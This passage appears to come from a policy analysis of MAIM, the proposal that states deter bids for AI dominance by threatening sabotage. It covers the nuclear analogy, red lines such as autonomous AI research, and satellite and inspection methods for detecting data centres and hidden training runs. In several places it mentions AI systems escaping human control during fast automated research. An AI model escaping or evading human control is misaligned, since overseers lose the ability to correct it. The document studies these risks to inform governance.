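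The later wording fits the evidence better. If MAIM already existed, governments with ambitious AI projects would expect rivals to disable those projects, and there is little sign that they expect this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, Michael Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. He adds that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat.

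Some critics ask why nobody has attacked. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter credits the journalist Robert Wright with the argument that, if superintelligence is as near as many forecasts suggest, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American projects. Abecassis also asks why states have so far used little beyond export controls. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence, though. Successful covert sabotage would leave little publicly visible, and perfect deterrence would leave no attacks to observe. In addition, no state has yet begun the fully autonomous recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues consider the clearest trigger.

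AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage, but it is not clear that governments expect it, and that expectation is what would deter them. This matters for the normative claim because a government cannot preserve a standoff that has yet to begin. It would have to create one by announcing threats and accepting its own vulnerability. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could instead harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation against any attacker. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear red lines and an agreed escalation ladder.

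### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MAIM as a counterpart to MAD, and Wildeford and Delaney tested it against the seven conditions they think made MAD stable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it can do harm. MAIM therefore doesn't depend on the ability to retaliate or on attribution (identifying who carried out an attack). The table lists the objections, with a judgement on how much of each survives the reply.

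| What makes MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney's objection to MAIM | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | AI advances in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies an attack | Remains |
| The victim sees the attack coming | States could hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge even an open one | Remains, and matters more |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker imitate another state | Mostly answered |
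| The victim's weapons survive | Nobody knows whether they would survive an AI-enabled attack | Answered |
| The victim's weapons reach their targets | Developers could rebuild, move or protect data centres | Remains, and matters more |
| The weapons do not escape control | AI systems might | Gives rivals a further motive for sabotage |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet operate on these principles | Remains |

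The reply is right about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney partly discuss what would happen if one country's AI attacked another country, while MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects. A state whose project has been sabotaged can usually still sabotage its rival's, because its spies and missiles don't depend on having the best AI. The state doesn't need to absorb a first strike and hit back.

The point about attribution is also correct, within limits. A government deciding whether to fund a bid for dominance only has to expect that somebody will stop it, without knowing who. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild attacks to warn the builder that it has crossed a line. The builder will miss this warning if it takes the attack for a software fault, and it cannot negotiate with an attacker it has failed to identify. It may also blame the wrong country. So although secrecy helps the sabotage,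 attribution matters whenever a state uses the ladder to communicate.

Because the reply removes the need for retaliation, it matters much more whether sabotage succeeds. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that halts its AI development loses the project, which is roughly what it would lose in a maiming attack. This raises the question of why it should stop voluntarily.

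The deterrence formula from the background section implies that a state relying on denial alone, without threatening punishment, needs very effective sabotage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bid for dominance is worth 100 if it succeeds, costs 10 to attempt, and has a 50 per cent chance of success without interference. Sabotage alone deters the bid only if it brings the chance of success below 10 per cent, which means defeating more than four out of five bids that would otherwise have succeeded. If there is also an 80 per cent chance of punishment costing 40, the expected punishment is 32. The bid then becomes unattractive below a 42 per cent chance of success, and sabotage needs to defeat only about one in six.

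The original proposal does include punishment. Its escalation ladder ends in broader hostilities, and *Superintelligence Strategy* refers in its conclusion to a "retaliatory response" to any attempt at a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and Schmidt's TIME article also says that destabilising projects must "provoke retaliation". Retaliation may mean only sabotage in response to a bid for dominance, which would be consistent with the later reply. But a threat against a country's other assets is punishment whatever it is called, and a defender of MAIM who gives up that threat has to show that denial alone is enough.

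Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage threats would still be useful against a state that could not be persuaded to stop. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might choose safer methods than a recursion in order to attract fewer attacks. And if it pressed on with a heavily protected project while refusing to negotiate, its rivals would learn what it intended. These effects could slow a bid for dominance and give warning of it, though that would achieve less than deterring it.

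They also compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison shows that states sometimes attack a project because of what it might later produce, but it shows less about great powers. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate against the United States, whereas China and the United States both have them. The early nuclear age is a closer comparison in one respect, because Truman faced a powerful rival that was building a bomb, and he did not attack.

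Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, under which a government could wait because its weapons would survive an attack. A government that waits under MAIM may lose its only chance to act, so it has to decide on the basis of a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, it has attacked a nuclear power for nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja concede the structural difference in their reply, but they do not remove this danger.

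The disagreement leads to opposite policies. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the Cold War that rivals should remain vulnerable. Mazarr concludes that each side needs something the other cannot destroy, and proposes mutual promises not to attack AI projects as well as better protection for them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes relying on resilience and cites the nuclear rivalry as its inspiration. Both lessons have a basis in history, because under MAD cities were vulnerable while the weapons that threatened them could survive an attack. It is unclear whether an AI project should count as a city or a weapon, because its owner could use it both to earn income and to dominate others.

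Hendrycks and Khoja are nevertheless right that MAIM could be useful without meeting all the same conditions as MAD. MAD survived even while some of its assumptions were under strain. They also expect less of MAIM, which only has to last for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. It would be fairer to judge MAIM by what any form of deterrence needs, including deterrence by denial.

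### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis had supplied such a test in April 2025. He draws on the general theory of deterrence, including earlier work by Mazarr, and none of his conditions assumes that the response must be retaliation. In the case of MAIM, the act to prevent is a bid for dominance, and the conditions are:

1. A state cannot make the bid without crossing the red line.
2. Other states can monitor the red line.
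3. They can communicate clearly where it is.
4. They are credibly able to carry out the threat.
5. They are credibly willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the state could gain from the bid.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and some can make up for others. If sabotage almost always works, the potential gain matters less, because the state has little chance of obtaining it. If the ability to sabotage is weak, the willingness to punish must be greater. The first three conditions are harder to replace. For example, a government that cannot tell whether its rival has begun a bid does not know when to use its weapon, however effective the weapon is.

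Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets the conditions for the red line, because progress towards autonomous AI research is gradual, developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less than they do. Jason Ross Arnold takes a similar view of how well states can observe rivals' progress in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

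Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. The exercises also reflect what players and organisers consider plausible, so they are only indirect evidence about real attacks. If he is right, MAIM would have to rely on threatening a punishment that outweighs what a government could gain from its project, and he expects this to bring a much greater danger of escalation. It would also depend on governments being willing to carry out the threat.

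He is most hopeful about the last condition, though only slightly. Governments do not have to be perfectly rational, and many dislike large gambles. A high chance of losing an expensive project might stop a cautious government even if the prize were large enough to make the bid worthwhile on average. But fear of a rival can make a cautious government reckless. Private companies also do much of the work, and a government may let them continue because it worries about falling behind.

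Abecassis regards the red line as MAIM's main weakness. He would move it from autonomous AI research to something states can see and interrupt earlier, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. States would then be deterring advanced AI development itself, and would have to give up some of its benefits for longer.

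## What would count as a bid for dominance

A bid for dominance is defined in terms of a result, a decisive strategic advantage, and a rival that waits for that result will act too late. The red line therefore has to be an earlier event that both sides can recognise and that a developer cannot avoid on the way to dominance.

### The intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold at an intelligence recursion, which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". The term describes a population of AI systems working on the next generation, whereas the older phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggested a single program rewriting its own code.

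They illustrate this with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. A developer running 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of a million researchers. Experiments would still need chips and time, so progress would not become a million times faster, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI development into one.

Suppose the leader starts *L* years ahead and then progresses at *m* times the ordinary pace, while its rival continues at the ordinary pace and copies nothing. After *t* years, the lead, measured in years of ordinary progress, is

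*L* + (*m* − 1)*t*.

If a leader starts six months ahead of a rival and then develops AI ten times as fast, its lead grows to five years after six months and to nine and a half years after a year. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion, in which each generation of AI builds the next, could bring dominance even without an "intelligence explosion". They also consider loss of control "highly likely" in a recursion at full speed, since people would have little time to check each generation.

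Some proponents of threatened sabotage reject artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a trigger because AI abilities arrive unevenly. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry", so there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives. They prefer to watch for sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology and autonomous AI research. Only autonomous research would directly speed up the development of the other two.

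Whether a project counts as a bid for dominance depends on what a developer does with its models, as well as what the models can do. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's critique describes the trigger as a particular use of AI, in which thousands of systems do fully automated AI research. A state could own models capable of this and stay within the limit by using them for something else. This rule would restrict ordinary AI less than a ban on the capability would, but a state could break it soon after deciding to.

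### Small steps and a late trigger

Wildeford and Delaney call the difficulty of responding to gradual progress the "salami slicing problem", after the tactic of taking something one thin slice at a time. They note that the rule against new nuclear powers largely avoids this problem because building a bomb is a distinct and visible act.

Abecassis objects that AI progress is general as well as gradual. A company that builds a better programming assistant has probably also built a better AI researcher, whether or not it meant to. If states banned developing such systems, and not just using them, they would forbid much of the ordinary progress that Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow. Developers can also extend a model's abilities later with further training or better tools, so a model might cross the line some months after its main training run ends.

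Drawing the line at recursive self-improvement avoids some of these difficulties, but Abecassis considers it "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Autonomous agents that write ordinary software would be acceptable, but the same agents might soon produce a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal if they were turned to AI research.

How much this matters depends on how long a recursion would take. Abecassis says only that some people think it could happen too quickly for others to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days to weeks, and reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

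Suppose a rival needs three weeks to confirm that a recursion has begun, two weeks to decide what to do, and four weeks to try each rung of the escalation ladder and see whether it worked. The rival would have time for five rungs if the recursion took six months, but none if it took six weeks. In the shorter case, it would have to begin with a severe attack, or authorise one in advance and act before it was sure. Either choice makes a mistaken attack more likely.

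The rival may also have less time than these projections imply, because it has to act before the leader can use its improving AI to defend the project against sabotage. The leader could reach that point well before superintelligence arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" starting research at machine speed. They use this possibility to explain why rivals would feel threatened, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that rivals would have plenty of time to respond.

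A red line at the recursion works only if the recursion is fast enough to threaten rivals and slow enough for them to interrupt. A tenfold speed-up might meet both requirements, but a much faster one would not. Nobody has yet run a recursion, so a cautious government would want a fallback. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that if the recursion proves too late a trigger, states could use the transparency measures that MAIM recommends to enforce earlier triggers.

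### Whether the line can be vague

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. A state deters by shaping its rival's view of the risks, which it can do through deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks as well as exact thresholds. They agree that a line can be too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example.

One analogy is cyber deterrence. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

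The comparison is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, so the only doubt is how much damage would bring a nuclear response. With a recursion, a rival may doubt whether anything has happened at all. The United States could also wait for the damage before retaliating, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before the harm occurs. Few governments gain anything from cutting off another country's electricity in peacetime, so the grid might have stayed on even without the threat, but AI companies profit from almost every step towards automated research.

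The other analogy is to laws that require people to behave "reasonably" without saying exactly what that means. Such laws are common, and people mostly manage to comply with them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that tax law, which avoids such terms, is unusually fragile. But vague laws work partly because courts interpret them and people can learn from earlier judgments. The United States and China have no such court. Under MAIM, the state that feels threatened would decide whether its rival had behaved reasonably, and would then carry out the punishment itself. Regular talks about particular research practices could supply some of the missing precedents. The analogy therefore gives a reason to hold such talks, but little reason to think that vagueness would work without them.

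The trigger for sabotage under MAIM is unclear. In Abecassis's own example of deterrence, American policy on Taiwan, a large-scale Chinese attack is an obvious trigger, but the United States does not say whether it would fight.

Vagueness has one advantage, in that it makes salami slicing more dangerous for the builder. Suppose a builder has automated half of its AI research and believes its rival will attack at some point between there and full automation, with every point equally likely. Automating the next ten percentage points carries a 20 per cent chance of an attack. If no attack comes, the chance rises to 25 per cent for the following ten points, then to 33, 50 and finally 100 per cent with each further ten. If the rival had instead drawn a precise line at full automation, the builder could have approached it without risking an attack.

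But this works only if the builder is sure that a line exists. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival is bluffing and will never attack, the risk of attack is 10 per cent at the first step and only about 17 per cent at the last, because each unanswered step makes a bluff seem more likely. A vague threat therefore loses credibility unless the rival responds to some of the early steps. If the rival relied on the mild early attacks that Hendrycks and Khoja suggest as warnings, it would have to sabotage research that the stated red line permits, well before any recursion.

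### AI research in 2026

Two American AI companies published figures in September 2026 that can be used to test the line on actual research. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, created an R&D Automation Index using a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

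Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, laboratories have no standard method for such measurements, and AI systems may end up grading AI-generated work. The 26 per cent figure is therefore rough, and a rival could not safely compare it with another company's.

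OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, as an automated researcher that could set its own research questions with less supervision.

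Neither company had begun a recursion by these measures. A company whose AI leads a quarter of its research under human supervision is still doing AI-assisted work, which the definition excludes. But it may already have as many agents as a recursion would involve. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, three times as many as in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration, although those imagined systems were far more capable. The trigger therefore has to be how much the agents do without people, rather than how many there are.

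A project that stops just short of full autonomy is a harder case. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder, which cites Amdahl's law. The law says that the part of a job nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual pace, the work as a whole goes

1 / (1 − *f*)

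times as fast. If *f* is 26 per cent, the speed-up is only about 1.35. If *f* is 90 per cent, it is tenfold. Anthropic's index may not measure shares of working time, and supervision takes time too, so these numbers are only a guide.

They do reveal a gap in the definition. A developer that automated nine-tenths of its research and left the rest to people would never start a recursion, but it could match the tenfold pace that Hendrycks and colleagues use to explain the danger. METR, which evaluates AI systems, makes a related criticism in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It says the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooks how much AI research could accelerate before full automation. A developer could exploit the gap by having an employee approve each new generation of AI without really examining it. A developer could also fall into the gap by accident.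 OpenAI says it wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, which could keep the project outside the definition however fast the research went.

A better line would depend on the speed of research, or on whether people could still understand and stop it. Both are hard to measure, even from inside a company. OpenAI warns that its overall progress will probably not keep pace with the activity it can count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Outsiders would therefore need evidence from inside the laboratories.

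Even good evidence might not produce agreement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes how some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Two governments could disagree in the same way about the same laboratory.

If a state fully automated AI research for commercial ends, that would still count as a bid for dominance. OpenAI gives aims of this sort for its own work, such as cheaper AI for people worldwide and faster progress on safety. But the definition of a recursion does not include its purpose, and a commercial recursion could produce the same lead and the same loss of control as a military one. An exception for commerce would also be useless, since any government could claim it.

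This makes the line more demanding than the phrase "bid for dominance" suggests, because a state could cross it without seeking to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies plan for a recursion, so a government that accepted the line would have to stop its own companies from pursuing those plans. The government might instead offer to share each new model with its rival. Sharing would address the fear of a growing lead if the rival had enough chips to use the models, but it would not address the fear that both would lose control.

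### Earlier lines and what they cost

Drawing the line earlier, for example at chip production or large data centres, as Abecassis proposes, leaves more time to respond but forbids more ordinary uses of AI. The line could also be a limit on the size of training runs, as in Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium.

| Red line | What it would prevent | What states would forgo |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous AI research | The recursion itself | Cheaper AI sooner, and fully automated work on safety |
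| Training runs above a set size | The largest new models | Better general models for science, medicine and business |
| Large concentrations of AI chips | Most advanced training, and running AI on a large scale | Many everyday AI services, unless inspectors could exempt them |
| Production of advanced AI chips | Growth in the total supply of computing power | Growth in almost every use of AI |

A limit on the computing power used in training runs is the easiest to state, because it is a number. Computing power also tracks ability fairly well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used for AI models and their scores on standard tests. But the limit would not stop developers from improving a model after its main training run, or from using thousands of copies of a permitted model to do research.

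In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, the computing power it allocated to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. This was one company in one week, but it suggests that if states limited the largest runs, developers would move much of the spare computing power to other research. States would probably have to keep lowering the limit, as Yudkowsky proposes, and would give up further useful models each time.

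Drawing the line at large data centres would also cover these substitutes, because the limit applies to the chips however their owner uses them. It would therefore also cover data centres that only answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a measure, intended mainly against smuggling, that could reduce this problem. Software built into the chips could let them run existing models but require permission to train new ones. A data centre could then serve its customers without producing a successor to the models it runs.

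Drawing the line at chip production would be the most expensive option, and it would contradict another part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy. They urge Western countries to build their own chip factories to reduce their dependence on Taiwan. Under this line, a factory built as insurance against an invasion of Taiwan would be grounds for sabotage. The line would also leave existing chips in use, preserving the advantage of whichever state already had the most.

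States could set more than one red line, each with its own response. An unusually large data centre might lead only to a demand for inspection, a refusal to allow one might lead to covert sabotage, and a recursion might lead to something more severe. This would spare most ordinary uses of AI but give governments more occasions to quarrel. How early the first serious response should come depends on how fast a recursion would be, which is disputed. A government can wait for a recursion to begin if it expects one to take a year, but has to act earlier and accept the loss of useful AI if it expects one to take a few weeks.

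## Whether rivals could see a bid in time

A state can enforce a red line only if it notices in time that a rival has crossed it. In his essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China cannot observe each other's AI development well enough for MAIM to work. He accepts that each would have reason to sabotage a rival on the verge of superintelligence, but doubts that either would know when the other had reached that point.

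### Arnold's argument

Arnold says the MAIM paper relies mainly on things a state can count, such as computing power, chips and data centres. He thinks they are a poor guide to how far a project has got, because progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from the same data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and its developers partly credited their algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

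DeepSeek-R1 shows that outsiders can misjudge the gap between AI developers. It is weaker evidence that a rival could secretly take the lead, because the model brought DeepSeek close to the leading American developers rather than past them. DeepSeek also published the model, which a state making a bid for dominance would have no reason to do.

Arnold also worries about speed and the number of places to watch. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts understood what had happened. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites, and there are more in Europe. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, when development needs fewer resources in one place. Arnold replies that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

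Spying could fill some of the gaps, but an agent who can report on a rival's progress can also steal the methods behind it, and the rival cannot easily tell which the agent intends to do. The rival may also plant false information to seem further behind than it is. During the Cold War the superpowers tacitly tolerated some espionage, though Arnold notes that botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation.

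China could probably detect an American bid more easily than the United States could detect a Chinese one, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. American agencies would find Chinese laboratories harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to download. Chinese threats would therefore be based on better information than American ones. Tighter security at American companies would narrow this gap, but only by leaving China less well informed.

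Poor information can lead a government to raise a false alarm or miss a real project. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. In his example of a missed project, American agencies overlook a powerful new model design until China has superintelligence. Fear of missing a project makes false alarms more dangerous, because a government that expects to be dominated will act on weaker evidence. Its rival can foresee this and may strike first.

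Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The talks and inspections recommended under MAIM would at least improve visibility.

They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make anyone better informed. But this does not answer Arnold's main point that a state needs good information to make threats of sabotage work. A state that relied on resilience, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend, could misjudge its rival's progress and still be fairly safe. The threat of sabotage also gives the builder a new reason to hide its project, because visible projects are the easiest to sabotage.

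### What outsiders can observe

A government trying to detect a bid for dominance needs to know whether a large enough facility exists, what it is running, how capable the resulting AI is, and what its owner intends.

The largest AI data centers are very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon and Anthropic share, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so its ranking of the top sites could be wrong, but it is unlikely to fail to recognize one as a large data center.

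Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how analysts interpret satellite images of such a site, here one in Inner Mongolia, China. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running by June 2025, because the structure was complete and moving fans had left coloured streaks in the image. In March 2026 another building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI concluded that it was not yet fully in use. Two months later, cars were parked outside and the fans were leaving streaks. By August the site had an estimated 170 MW and the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

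A rival watching Horinger would have had about 20 months' warning before the first building opened, which is ample time to prepare a response. But the rival would have learned only that Huawei would have a large data centre, not how Huawei would use it.

Much less is publicly known about AI data centres in China than about those in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its tracker covered 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of what open sources can verify. Yet Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Public trackers show only the minimum that a government could know, because intelligence agencies can also use informants, intercepted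 messages and their own satellites.

Finding out what a data centre is running is harder. Its owner can divide it among many users, or switch it from training new models to serving customers, without changing the outside of the building. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Satellite images could not have shown the terms of Anthropic's access, which Cleanview, a market research firm, takes from a SpaceX filing.

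An intelligence recursion would be especially hard to recognise from outside because much of it would consist of running existing models as researchers, and commercial AI services run them too. Large sites are therefore weak evidence of a bid. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI.

Anyone can test a model that its developer has released, but a state making a bid would probably keep its best model secret. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with better tools. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that no comparable test can predict harmful outcomes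 from AI. Researchers can examine models' inner workings, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

Intentions leave no physical trace. A spy might learn what a government plans, but the plan could change the following week. A recursion would cross the line whatever its purpose, but the rival would still want to know the purpose when deciding how severely to respond.

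### Smaller and more scattered projects

Large data centres are conspicuous mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find undisguised sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size may occupy only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment that would look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

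The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre in its sample above that size but missed the smaller ones. Governments may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten also think a state trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or even, with difficulty, 100,000.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine whether a rival could hide a training run on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and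 the hardware would be hard to reach for repairs. Building the site would also require shipyards and cable-laying vessels that others can watch. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground sites, or sites disguised as ordinary industry, more likely.

Chip records give a rough limit on what a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. The untraced chips might therefore be enough for one of the world's largest data centres, but a site that size would be hard to hide. Their owners could hide them more easily by spreading them across many small sites,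 but the chips would then be harder to use together.

Two technical trends could make a bid easier to hide. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, which is below the size that satellites can reliably find. New training methods could also reduce how much data chips have to exchange, letting a developer spread one training run over several distant sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says visibility is probably high while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but warns that this could change.

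These trends are more worrying if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability than if the danger comes from one project's lead over others. A hidden project with 10,000 chips would have less than 1 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Unless the project's algorithms were secret, the owners of the largest sites could use them too and would still be far ahead. A small project could more easily produce a dangerous cyberweapon, or an AI that escaped control, than overtake every rival in general AI research.

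### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms if few projects cross the line. Suppose that 5 per cent of suspected projects do, that a government detects 80 per cent of those, and that 10 per cent of innocent projects also raise an alarm. Out of 1,000 suspected projects:

| | Raise an alarm | Raise no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the line | 40 | 10 | 50 |
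| Innocent | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are true, or about 30 per cent. In general, if a share *b* of projects cross the line, the system detects a share *d* of these, and a share *f* of innocent projects raise an alarm, the proportion of alarms that are true is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Detecting every guilty project would raise this proportion only to about 34 per cent. Reducing false alarms from 10 per cent of innocent projects to 1 per cent would raise it to about 81 per cent. An intelligence agency that worried only about missing a guilty project would probably put too little effort into reducing false alarms.

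A second source also helps. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, about 77 per cent of projects that raised both alarms would be over the line. But requiring both alarms would miss 18 of the 50 guilty projects instead of 10. The sources would also have to differ in kind. Satellite images and electricity records can mislead in the same way, because both mainly measure the size of a site.

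In the earlier example of an uncertain shift in power, the rival attacked once it thought a shift was more than about 43 per cent likely. If it believed that every project over the line would produce such a shift, it would take two alarms to justify an attack. After the first, the rival would have to decide whether it could safely wait for the second.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5 per cent of suspected projects cross the line, a share nobody can yet estimate from experience. If the threat of sabotage deterred most states, so that only 1 per cent of suspected projects crossed the line, only about 7 per cent of alarms would be true. A government should therefore trust any particular alarm less when deterrence is working well. If none of the 250 Chinese data centres in Strider's report housed a project that crossed the line, the same system would still raise 25 alarms.

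### Obtaining inspections by threat

Inspections are the obvious way to sort true alarms from false ones, but Abecassis's circularity objection applies if a state can get inspections only by making threats. In the example, a state that threatened every project that set off an alarm would threaten 95 innocent projects to reach 40 guilty ones.

If the state instead demands an inspection after each alarm, a refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when fewer innocent owners refuse. Suppose all 40 guilty owners refuse. If half of the innocent owners also refuse, to protect commercial or military secrets, about 46 per cent of those refusing are guilty. If one in ten innocent owners refuses, about 81 per cent of those refusing are guilty.

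Threats of sabotage are therefore easier to aim once inspections have become routine and owners can accept them without losing secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. A state that threatened its rival without such an agreement would have no accepted rule to point to, and Abecassis adds that it would have to scrutinise any access it won by coercion very carefully. A rival that admitted inspectors under threat might show them only what it wanted them to see.

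The circularity is thus a more serious problem at the beginning than later. The two governments could avoid much of it by agreeing on inspections while neither suspected the other of an imminent bid.

### How ready the methods are

Analysts have shown they can find large data centres and follow their construction from outside. Methods for checking what happens inside are mostly still research and proposals. A RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways to verify large-scale AI work. The table also includes chip tracking and AI inspectors, which Hendrycks and colleagues favour.

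| Method | What it would reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip has run | Some exist for ordinary cybersecurity, but rivals could not yet rely on them |
| Devices that copy data passing between chips | Whether the work matches the owner's declaration | Needs suitable devices and new methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs further research and tamper-proof equipment |
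| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false declarations, plans | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in an owner's account | Has precedents, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Potentially all of these | In use, with uncertain results |
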